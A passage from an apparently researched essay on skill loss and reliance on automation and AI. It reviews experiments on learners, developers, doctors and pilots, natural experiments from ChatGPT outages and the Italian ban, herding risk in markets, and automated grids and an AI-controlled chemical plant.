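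The first version had a serious flaw in how it excluded people. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 who had AI, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. In the corrected version, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took first, without AI. They also gave the people working alone a sidebar with solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

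Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the group averages ÷ standard deviation of individual scores.

In the corrected version, d was 0.20, which is conventionally a small effect. For reading it was 0.42.

The harm seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the corrected version, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, well above the 77% of people working alone. This suggests that more able or more determined people were less inclined to use it. The groups' scores on the first test did not differ significantly, but that test had only three easy problems and could well have missed a difference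 in ability.

Missed practice could explain most of the gap in scores, since people without AI had just worked through a dozen fraction problems while many of the others had copied answers. Missed practice explains the extra skipping less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that people skipped more because instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. But the stakes were very low, as pay did not depend on correct answers and skipping carried no penalty. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the effect may have faded by the next day.

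Missed practice is a greater danger for someone learning a job. In a randomized experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code for the programming language Python. According to the AI company Anthropic's account of the work, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, either by hand or with an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. They then took a quiz without AI.

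The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a large difference (d = 0.74). The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging (finding out why code doesn't work), which people would need to do if the AI's code failed. The developers who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

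Here too, results varied with how people used the AI. Four people who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took about 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the researchers formed them afterwards from screen recordings, so they don't prove that asking better questions protects learning. The quiz also came straight after the task. Still, the AI group as a whole learned less of a new skill, though nobody lost an existing one. This fits Bainbridge's concern about a second generation of operators who have never run the plant by hand.

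### Four days without language models

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten people in South Korea to give up language models for four consecutive working days, which can show effects on a working day that short tests miss. All ten were frequent users who scored as dependent on a questionnaire. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. They wrote diary entries whenever they wanted to use a model, reflected on each day, and gave an interview of about an hour at the end.

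Participants abandoned or postponed some tasks. One student gave up organising information, another put tasks off until the study was over, and the DJ decided that looking up equipment wasn't worth the time. Other work continued more slowly or to a lower standard. The English teacher had underestimated how long it would take to find materials, and a graduate student sent a professor emails in imperfect English. Several people found choosing search terms tiring. Asking a colleague felt like an imposition, and one participant feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up.

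Participants also understood their work better because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and they again felt that the results belonged to them. With less time, they had to decide which tasks mattered, and some realised that they had been delegating the core of their profession. Two of those who turned to other people found them more helpful than the models.

Oh and colleagues call language models infrastructure because people had arranged their work around instant help, noticed how much they relied on it only when it was gone, and were expected by those around them to use it. One student's professor, for example, had told him to use a model to get paperwork over with. On this view, the gaps in people's work are signs that they have adapted to a tool rather than personal failings.

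Most of these people suffered only delay and irritation, which is not dependence in the stricter sense. T_h, the time to serious harm, was evidently longer than four days for most of their tasks. They also knew when the models would return, so they could wait. But one student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she could not do one without ChatGPT. Voluntary studies tend to miss people who cannot go without the models. This study also had no comparison group and relied on participants' own accounts of their work.

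### Doctors who look for polyps

Colonoscopy offers a better test of established skills, because the same doctors examine patients with and without AI and clinics record the results. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

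Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, carried out both sets. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

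A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists other possible explanations, including trends over time, changes in the mix of patients, and the season. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

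The most specific reasons for doubt come from the Polish paper itself. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would be expected if chance had inflated their early figures.

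Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations (25.3%) than before they had any AI (28.4%), though the difference was not statistically significant. The software may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, but the later patients could equally have had fewer adenomas to find.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the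 six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

The studies' results can be partly reconciled. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once people stop using the software. That would be reassuring if a system were withdrawn permanently, but not if it failed suddenly and operators had to take over a task it had been helping with minutes earlier. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. For this group, the trial's confidence interval is compatible with a moderate fall, from 28% to about 23%, as well as with a small rise.

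By the final phase, the less experienced Norwegians had practised for about two more years on average, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who began with high detection rates continued to improve in examinations without AI, while those who began with low rates showed no significant change. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six people.

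Whether patients are better off overall depends on how often the software is unavailable. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, the detection rate rose by four percentage points at sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Suppose that this gain and the six-point Polish loss are both real, and let q be the share of examinations in which the software is off. The two effects cancel out when

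4 × (1 − q) = 6 × q, so q = 40%.

The software would have to be off in two out of five examinations before introducing it left patients as a whole worse off. An average like this is a fair guide only when each failure harms few people, which is not the case in a long blackout.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill, putting less effort into spotting polyps and more into exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without the AI, and separate records of performance with and without it. The Polish team replied that its work was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. Separate records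 would also be useful in any control room, because an average over all days would hide a decline on the days without automation.

### Pilots without the autopilot

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots through about five hours of tests in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with navigation computers. The researchers removed different kinds of automation in turn and graded how the pilots performed.

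The pilots could still steer with the autopilot off and without the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls, going off course in only one of 48 arrival tasks. They missed more assigned altitudes, five in 48 compared with one when the autopilot was on. Their speed control worsened most when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised flying with all of these aids off, so their steering skill had lasted well without much use.

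The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Without the navigation computer, they had to use older radio beacons, keep track of their position and work out what came next. All but one made at least one significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Most could still operate the beacon equipment, but they failed to check the chart at the right moment.

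The researchers also caused three instrument failures after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what to do. When one altimeter gave false readings, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 flew on until they triggered a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling, and half of the pilots triggered it four times or more.

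This supports Bainbridge's prediction that diagnosis would fade, but gives less support to her prediction that hand control would too. However, the researchers had not tested the same pilots before they got used to automation, and some of the failures might have been too hard for any pilot. The pilots also couldn't rely on their copilot, who had instructions not to point out problems. An earlier experiment that Casner and colleagues describe did have a baseline. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Control of the aircraft held up well, but memory for procedures and awareness of position had declined significantly. The Polish colonoscopy team, however, cites later research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual skills.

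The simulator results give only qualified support for practice as a remedy. Seven of the pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the rest. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few familiar faults. A water utility that rehearses the same pump failure every year may have the same problem.

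Attention may matter as much as practice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills fresh, or good pilots may concentrate better. Casner and colleagues recommend closer monitoring and more frequent practice of navigation and diagnosis, but they question how well people can keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails.

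### From one operator to a whole utility

These experiments measure individuals, mostly over minutes or months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap between the two main kinds of evidence about AI. Controlled trials can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups, while companies' usage data cover many people but don't record what they learn. Neither can yet show whether a whole profession is becoming less skilled.

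The gap is even wider for infrastructure. The doctors in Poland and Norway had the same instruments with or without AI, and the clinics still employed them. An automated utility may no longer have its experienced operators or its hand-operated equipment. To measure the effect by experiment, researchers would need many similar utilities, and some would have to delay automation for years to serve as a comparison group.

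## What AI outages reveal about workers and markets

Researchers can seldom take automation away from a whole profession, but technical faults sometimes do. When ChatGPT goes down, millions of people lose it at once, while doing real work with real money at stake. Economists call such an event a *natural experiment* because, much like random assignment, it changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to who they are or what they are doing.

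Comparing workers who use AI with those who don't can mislead, because early adopters may be more skilled or motivated. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues argue in *Beyond Code* (2025) that a sudden loss of access affects all users at once, whatever their reasons for adopting the tool.

The timing of an outage has to be unrelated to the work being studied. A software bug has nothing to do with share prices, but a burst of financial news might send so many people to a chatbot that it fails, and an economist could then mistake the effects of the news for those of the outage. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services, attributes 19% of the model failures with a stated cause to overload and 27% to cloud suppliers, but providers give no cause in 95% of their reports.

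Most outages also end within hours. Outages can show how quickly people find a substitute, but not whether people have lost a skill, because nobody measured how well they worked before they had AI. The laboratory experiments are better for measuring skill loss.

### How often AI services fail

Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, analysed American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a day as disrupted when a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, which means it was disrupted on more than two in five days that quarter.

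Part of this increase comes from having more users. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. This kept its median for the whole period low, so its reports could pass ten times the median just because more people were using it. ChatGPT already had a large audience, and its median daily reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later. Ookla's count is a reasonable measure of how many people an outage affects, but a poor measure of how often the software fails.

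The providers' own uptime figures are easier to interpret. The Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centres, reported that the connection other companies' software uses to reach Claude was available 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April. The institute considers that level, equivalent to about 20 hours of disruption, substandard for business use. In September, Notebookcheck reported 90-day availability of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of lost service.

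A second AI service protects users only if it keeps working when the first fails. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called the coincidence unusual. If each were down 0.5% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would be down together for about 4 seconds a year.

A longer overlap therefore suggests some connection, although the providers had identified no common cause when CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* appeared. The services may have shared a supplier, or the failure may have cascaded as people leaving ChatGPT overloaded its rivals. User reports were also very uneven, peaking at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT but only about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok, according to Notebookcheck.

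Shared suppliers have caused trouble before. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in October 2025 that spread to AI platforms. The Amazon failure alone produced more than 315,000 reports in the United States. During an outage that affected Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa advised people to use alternative tools for critical tasks. It had seen no direct effect on campus users by then, which suggests that a worldwide outage need not do serious harm.

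### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 because of privacy concerns and lifted the block about four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to test how far programmers relied on it. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the first four working days of the ban with the same weekdays one week earlier:

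effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

Subtracting the other countries' change removes anything that affected all four, such as the approach of Easter.

The ban had no significant effect on overall output. About 23% of users produced something on an average day, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about one percentage point. This is evidence against strong dependence on ChatGPT at that date, when it was only four months old. However, the chance that a user closed an issue (a bug report or other listed task) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or by about a third.

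Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them code with errors they couldn't recognise, though it may simply have distracted them.

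The ban was a weak test of life without AI because many programmers could still get help from other AI tools. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, still worked, as did early versions of Claude and of Google's chatbot. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a computer appear to be in another country.

Bonabi and colleagues studied the same ban and reached a different result. They compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal during the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after. Without ChatGPT, productivity fell by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, the opposite of Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding.

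Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short, because programmers design, write, test and revise code over longer cycles. A programmer who has already planned a feature can spend the first week writing it, and may miss the AI only when planning the next one. But a longer study also gives other differences between countries more time to affect the result. The two teams also measured output differently.

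If output is proportional to time, a 6.4% loss equals about half an hour of an eight-hour day. This average includes people who never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of the people included used it, the loss among users would be about 26%, which is serious but far from a standstill.

The effects of losing AI access varied across other professions. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Wu cites a 2025 paper by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down. They had apparently learned its methods, gaining skill rather than losing it. As in the laboratory experiments, it may matter whether an assistant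 teaches its users or does the work for them.

*AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that AI raises productivity by 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and even less in natural experiments. The review attributes the smaller gains outside the laboratory to the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. People who lose a tool at work can also reorder their tasks or ask a colleague, which a timed test usually prevents.

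AI outages upset some users. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examines Reddit discussions of the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024 and finds frustration, anxiety, jokes and attempts to cope. It describes reliance on AI as both emotional and practical. But people who discuss an outage online probably mind it more than most users, so their posts cannot show how common these reactions are.

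### Programmers wait, but their programs keep running

AI now writes much more code than it did in 2023, so the Italian results may understate how much programmers rely on it today. Wu's registry covers January 2025 to October 2026, and Wu pairs it with Ethereum blockchain records. Some traders on Ethereum write programs that look for price differences between exchanges and profit from them within a single transaction. The blockchain records both the release of each new program and every trade it makes, so Wu could observe how traders build software separately from how it runs.

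When Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour disruption, the number of operators releasing a new trading program that day fell to 67% of normal (95% confidence interval, 49% to 92%). It was 66% of normal two days later and 123% three days later, although this rebound was not statistically significant. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. The same operators' releases of other kinds of software hardly changed.

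Trading by programs already in operation continued at 99% of its usual rate (interval: 96% to 102%) during outages at any of the 17 model providers that Wu studied. A trading program has to decide within milliseconds, but a language model takes seconds to answer, so developers use AI to write the program and then run it without AI. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell sharply during outages, but such sales depend on price movements, and Wu does not explain the drop.

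For infrastructure, this separation is partly reassuring, because a pump controller that an AI helped to write will not stop when the AI does. But if the controller needs a repair during an outage and its engineers can't or won't fix it without AI, the length of the outage adds to T_m, the time people need to take control. A three-day delay matters little for a new trading program but could be far too long for a water plant.

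The study can't distinguish operators who couldn't write code by hand from those who chose to wait a few hours, which is sensible when the work isn't urgent. The evidence was also weaker on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. Two days after a long disruption, 12% fewer operators released programs there, but when Wu pooled all the providers, releases did not fall during outage hours.

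### When investors lose their adviser

Unlike these programs, human investors can consult AI while they trade. Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines the American stock market during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. The outages lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours, and all overlapped with trading hours.

The study divides each outage into five-minute intervals and compares trading in each stock with trading at the same times on the five previous trading days. On 20 March 2023, for example, ChatGPT went down at 12:41 and was still down when the market closed. The study compares those 40 intervals with the same 40 on earlier days, leaving out 15 March because ChatGPT had another outage then. The final sample has 2,340 stocks and about 1.56 million observations. Brokers often fill retail trades, those of individual investors, away from the exchanges at prices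 a fraction of a cent better than the public quote, and the study uses this to pick them out.

| Measure | Change while ChatGPT was down |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −15% |
| Effective spread (a cost of trading immediately) | −4.4% |
| Volatility specific to one firm | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
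| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Retail trading still fell when the study excluded days with company news or major economic announcements. A test that dated each outage one day earlier showed no significant effect, as expected.

Investors also seemed to disagree more about individual stocks during the outages, and stocks moved together less. Within an industry, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 20.8% in normal times. Retail investors tended more to trade against overnight price moves, buying what had fallen and selling what had risen. Such traders help the market because they take the other side when many people want to trade in the same direction.

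ChatGPT outages seem to have made the market calmer and cheaper to trade in, so in this study the danger to investors as a group came when the service was working.

### How a shared adviser makes errors line up

An individual investor who misjudges a company usually does little harm to the market, because somebody else makes the opposite mistake. A shared adviser can weaken this protection in several steps:

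1. Without the adviser, investors read different sources and make different errors. Some overvalue a stock and others undervalue it.
2. Many of them then put similar questions to the same model, and it gives them similar answers.
3. If an answer is wrong, their errors now point in the same direction, so their orders no longer cancel out.
4. The price moves too far and later reverses. Meanwhile, the dealers who trade with these investors face more risk and charge more for it.
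5. If the model makes the same mistake about a whole industry, owning many stocks in that industry gives little protection.

The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. Suppose that n investors each make an error of typical size σ, and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The typical error of their average opinion is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 10,000 investors each misjudge a stock's value by about 10% and their errors are independent, their average estimate is typically off by only 0.1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average is typically off by about 3.2%, more than 30 times as much. Adding more investors who consult the same model hardly helps, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

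Xiaoxue He found some evidence for the fourth step. When ChatGPT was working, heavy retail selling was followed by a further price fall over the next 15 minutes and then a reversal over three to five days. This pattern weakened during outages, which suggests that ChatGPT had contributed to overreaction. Heavy buying was not followed by a similar reversal. The evidence for the third step is mixed. The balance between buying and selling was steadier when ChatGPT was working, but orders were not significantly more one-sided.

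The 27.5% fall in market-level volatility deserves the most caution. All the stocks share the same market movements, so the 1.56 million observations provide only 21 outages' worth of evidence about this volatility, and a few calm afternoons could strongly affect the estimate. If the estimate is taken literally, ChatGPT's availability raises market-level volatility by 38% (1 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 1.38). That is a large effect to attribute to a tool whose absence removed about 6% of retail trading, and American share prices were fairly calm in 2023 and 2024.

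The study covers only ChatGPT. If some investors switched to another AI service during the outages, the study probably underestimates the effect of AI as a whole. It also has no data on individual accounts or on what people asked, so it cannot connect anyone's trade to an answer they received. The stocks in the sample are popular with retail investors, and the effect may be smaller for other stocks.

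### Better informed and more alike

Other economists have interpreted similar facts more favourably. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, also found that trading volume, price impact and volatility fell during ChatGPT outages, and concluded that investors were trading on less information. Volume fell more for companies that had just released news, when a tool that reads documents quickly should be most useful. Over the long run, AI-assisted trading made prices more informative.

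Price impact alone cannot settle the disagreement, because informed trades and overreactions both move prices. Afterwards, the price should stay near its new level if the information was good and drift back if it wasn't. The reversal after heavy selling supports the view that investors overreacted, but the lack of one after heavy buying does not.

Xiaoxue He also cites several results that favour AI. Ecker and colleagues examined a large set of investors' questions to an AI service and linked its use to better-informed trading, but also to lower liquidity. Even-Tov and colleagues found that Italian investors' portfolios became more volatile during the 2023 ban and that the stocks in them moved together more, which suggests ChatGPT had been helping people spread their risks. In laboratory herding experiments, Hansen and Lee found that AI agents relied more on their own information than humans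 do.

Professional investors may gain more than individuals. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns 3–5% a year higher than non-users, and uses ChatGPT outages to check that AI use caused the difference. Other kinds of funds had no significant gain.

Both interpretations can be right, because AI can make each investor more accurate while making the market as a whole less accurate. In the example above, suppose the model halves each person's typical error from 10% to 5% but raises the correlation between errors from zero to 0.1. The group's typical error then rises from 0.1% to 1.6%. The problem would not correct itself, because each investor is still better off with the model and has no reason to give it up.

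### Shared models and shared suppliers

Financial authorities have warned about this kind of herding for several years. A study by Xiaoxue He cites warnings from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and, in 2025, the Bank of England. The study links these warnings to concern about concentration, the risk that a fault or bias in one dominant service could affect a large part of the market. It was on the programme of a June 2026 conference on AI and systemic risk held by the Bank of Finland and the European Systemic Risk Board. SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng works, reports that the Financial Stability Board and the American audit regulator have cited the study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao.

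Herding and concentration require different precautions. A bank that can switch between two AI services is better protected against an outage, but it may get the same wrong answer from both if their makers trained them on similar data. Cheng draws a similar distinction in an interview with Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. He sees no reason to fear that the failure of one tool would shut down the market, because large institutions use several. He is more worried that if nearly everyone followed AI there would "only be one voice in the market", and he doubts that the few who disagreed would be heard.

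The outage of 3 September weakens Cheng's reassurance somewhat, because three competing services failed on the same morning. A bank could test its dependence by switching off all outside AI services for a day and recording which tasks stop. A regulator could look for herding by putting the same investment questions to several leading models and measuring how often they make the same mistake.

Cheng wants governments to evaluate the tools' limitations so that institutions do not each have to repeat the work. This would save money, but if firms stopped doing their own checks, a flaw that the official testers missed could affect all of them at once.

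## The service record of automatic grids, plants and blockchains

Some electricity grids have rerouted power by themselves for more than a decade, and Bitcoin has recorded payments since January 2009. ChatGPT, by comparison, opened to the public only in late 2022. The longer records of grids and Bitcoin show how often automatic systems fail in ordinary use and how often people have had to step in.

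### Power lines that reroute themselves

Suppose a local power line serves 2,000 customers in four sections of 500, and a branch falls on the second section. A breaker at the substation cuts off the whole line. On an ordinary line, everybody may wait while a crew drives along it looking for the branch. On an automated line, the steps are:

1. Sensors measure the surge of current, and software works out which section the fault is in.
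2. Switches open on both sides of the second section and isolate it.
3. The breaker closes again, which restores the 500 customers in the first section.
4. A tie switch, which normally stays open, connects the third and fourth sections to a neighbouring line. Some systems first check that the extra 1,000 customers won't overload it.
5. A crew goes straight to the second section, where the last 500 customers are still waiting, and removes the branch.

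Software can complete the first four steps in under a minute. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) analysed 266 such operations at five utility companies over a year. The utilities estimated that about 462,000 customers would have lost power for at least five minutes without the equipment. With it, about 254,000 did, which is 45% fewer, and the total time customers spent without power fell by 51%.

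Some of the utilities required an operator to approve the switching, which seems to have added little to the time customers spent without power. Full automation reduced the number of interrupted customers by 55%, compared with 35% where an operator had to approve. But the industry counts an interruption only once it has lasted five minutes, and approval can take about that long. Full automation reduced the total minutes without power by 53%, compared with 47% with operator approval. The utilities also had different equipment and lines, so operator approval may not explain even this smaller gap.

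These percentages depend on estimates of what would have happened otherwise. Chattanooga, Tennessee, offers a comparison of actual records. EPB, the city's utility, spent about $48.4 million on 1,200 automatic switches and sensors. According to *ICE Calculator Case Study*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the average customer's time without power under normal conditions fell from 112 minutes a year to 61.8, and interruptions fell from 1.42 a year to 0.69. The average length of an interruption is the first figure divided by the second:

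before: 112 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 79 minutes

after: 61.8 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 90 minutes.

The remaining interruptions were therefore slightly longer on average. The switches handled the faults that software could bypass and left those that needed a repair, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that crews became slower. Customers clearly gained, though this is a mild case of average service improving while the typical failure gets worse.

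Automation also helped in a severe storm in July 2012, when it restored some customers' power within five minutes. The laboratory estimated that these customers would otherwise have waited an average of 16.8 hours. EPB (2025) puts the average reduction in outage time since the system's launch at about 59% a year, based on a study by Bento Lobo, an economist at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga.

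Duke Energy Florida (2026) reports that automatic switching, which covers 82% of its 2 million customers, prevented more than 280,000 extended outages and 300,000 hours without power in 2025, an average of nine minutes across all its customers. The average customer still lost power for about 64 minutes, the lowest figure in more than two decades. The company attributes this record largely to "grid hardening", its work to strengthen the network against weather. If it counted prevented and actual outage time in the same way, switching cut outage time by about 12% in a year without a direct hit from a hurricane. Switching prevented far more outage time in 2024, including some 3.3 million hours during Hurricane Milton.

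The benefit of these switches is hard to see in national figures. Americans lost power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, and hurricanes and other major events accounted for 80% of that, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). Excluding major events, the average has stayed at about two hours a year since 2013, even as utilities installed more of the switches. Ageing equipment may have cancelled out the gains, or too few lines may have the switches, so it would be a mistake to expect Chattanooga's results everywhere.

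The switches need a lot of upkeep. The U.S. Department of Energy lists battery failures among the most common problems, and found that automatic devices need more frequent software updates than older equipment. Southern Company, which serves several southeastern states, needed 20 standard configurations for its lines, although its suppliers had offered two or three. The communications network has to be more resilient than the grid, because it must work when the grid is damaged. In Massachusetts, the utility NSTAR found places where its radio network couldn't reach the new switches. But when the automation fails, a crew can still find the fault as crews did before automation. T_m, the time to manual control, stays short as long as the utility keeps enough crews, and it needs crews anyway to repair the lines.

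### An AI at the valves

Chemical plants have used automatic controllers for decades, but operators still handle the parts of the process that the controllers can't. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators had to set two valves by hand on a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Rain or snow could disrupt the column by suddenly changing the temperature, and operators had to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible.

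The control-systems company Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, gave this task to an AI in January 2022. The AI had learned on a simulator of the plant through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. Engineers then compared its decisions with past and live data, and operators entered its recommended settings by hand to see whether they worked. After these checks, the AI controlled the valves directly for 35 days in a row. Yokogawa (2022) reports that people monitored the column but essentially never had to intervene, and that all the butadiene met the required standard.

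The plant kept its independent protections, including interlocks, which block an operation unless conditions are safe, and emergency shutoff and fire protection systems. Staff also had a plan for an AI malfunction. Operators could override the AI but were unsure when to do so. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

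ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant in April 2022, formally adopted the AI in March 2023 after nearly a year of further use. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI kept operation stable through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C, used 40% less steam than manual control, and remained usable without a change of model after maintenance work had altered the plant. According to the later account, engineers put a new version into service in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, and staff are still refining it. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but people have clearly worked on the model regularly.

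The staff say they could stop the AI if something went wrong and return to normal operation, which for these two valves meant skilled manual control. Yokogawa says one benefit of the AI is that the plant no longer needs highly experienced operators to do this around the clock, and a plant manager has cited the retirement of such operators as a reason for using AI. Bainbridge warned about this situation. A drill in which newer operators ran the column by hand in a snowstorm would show whether the fallback still exists. However, the operators say they have learned new techniques by watching the AI.

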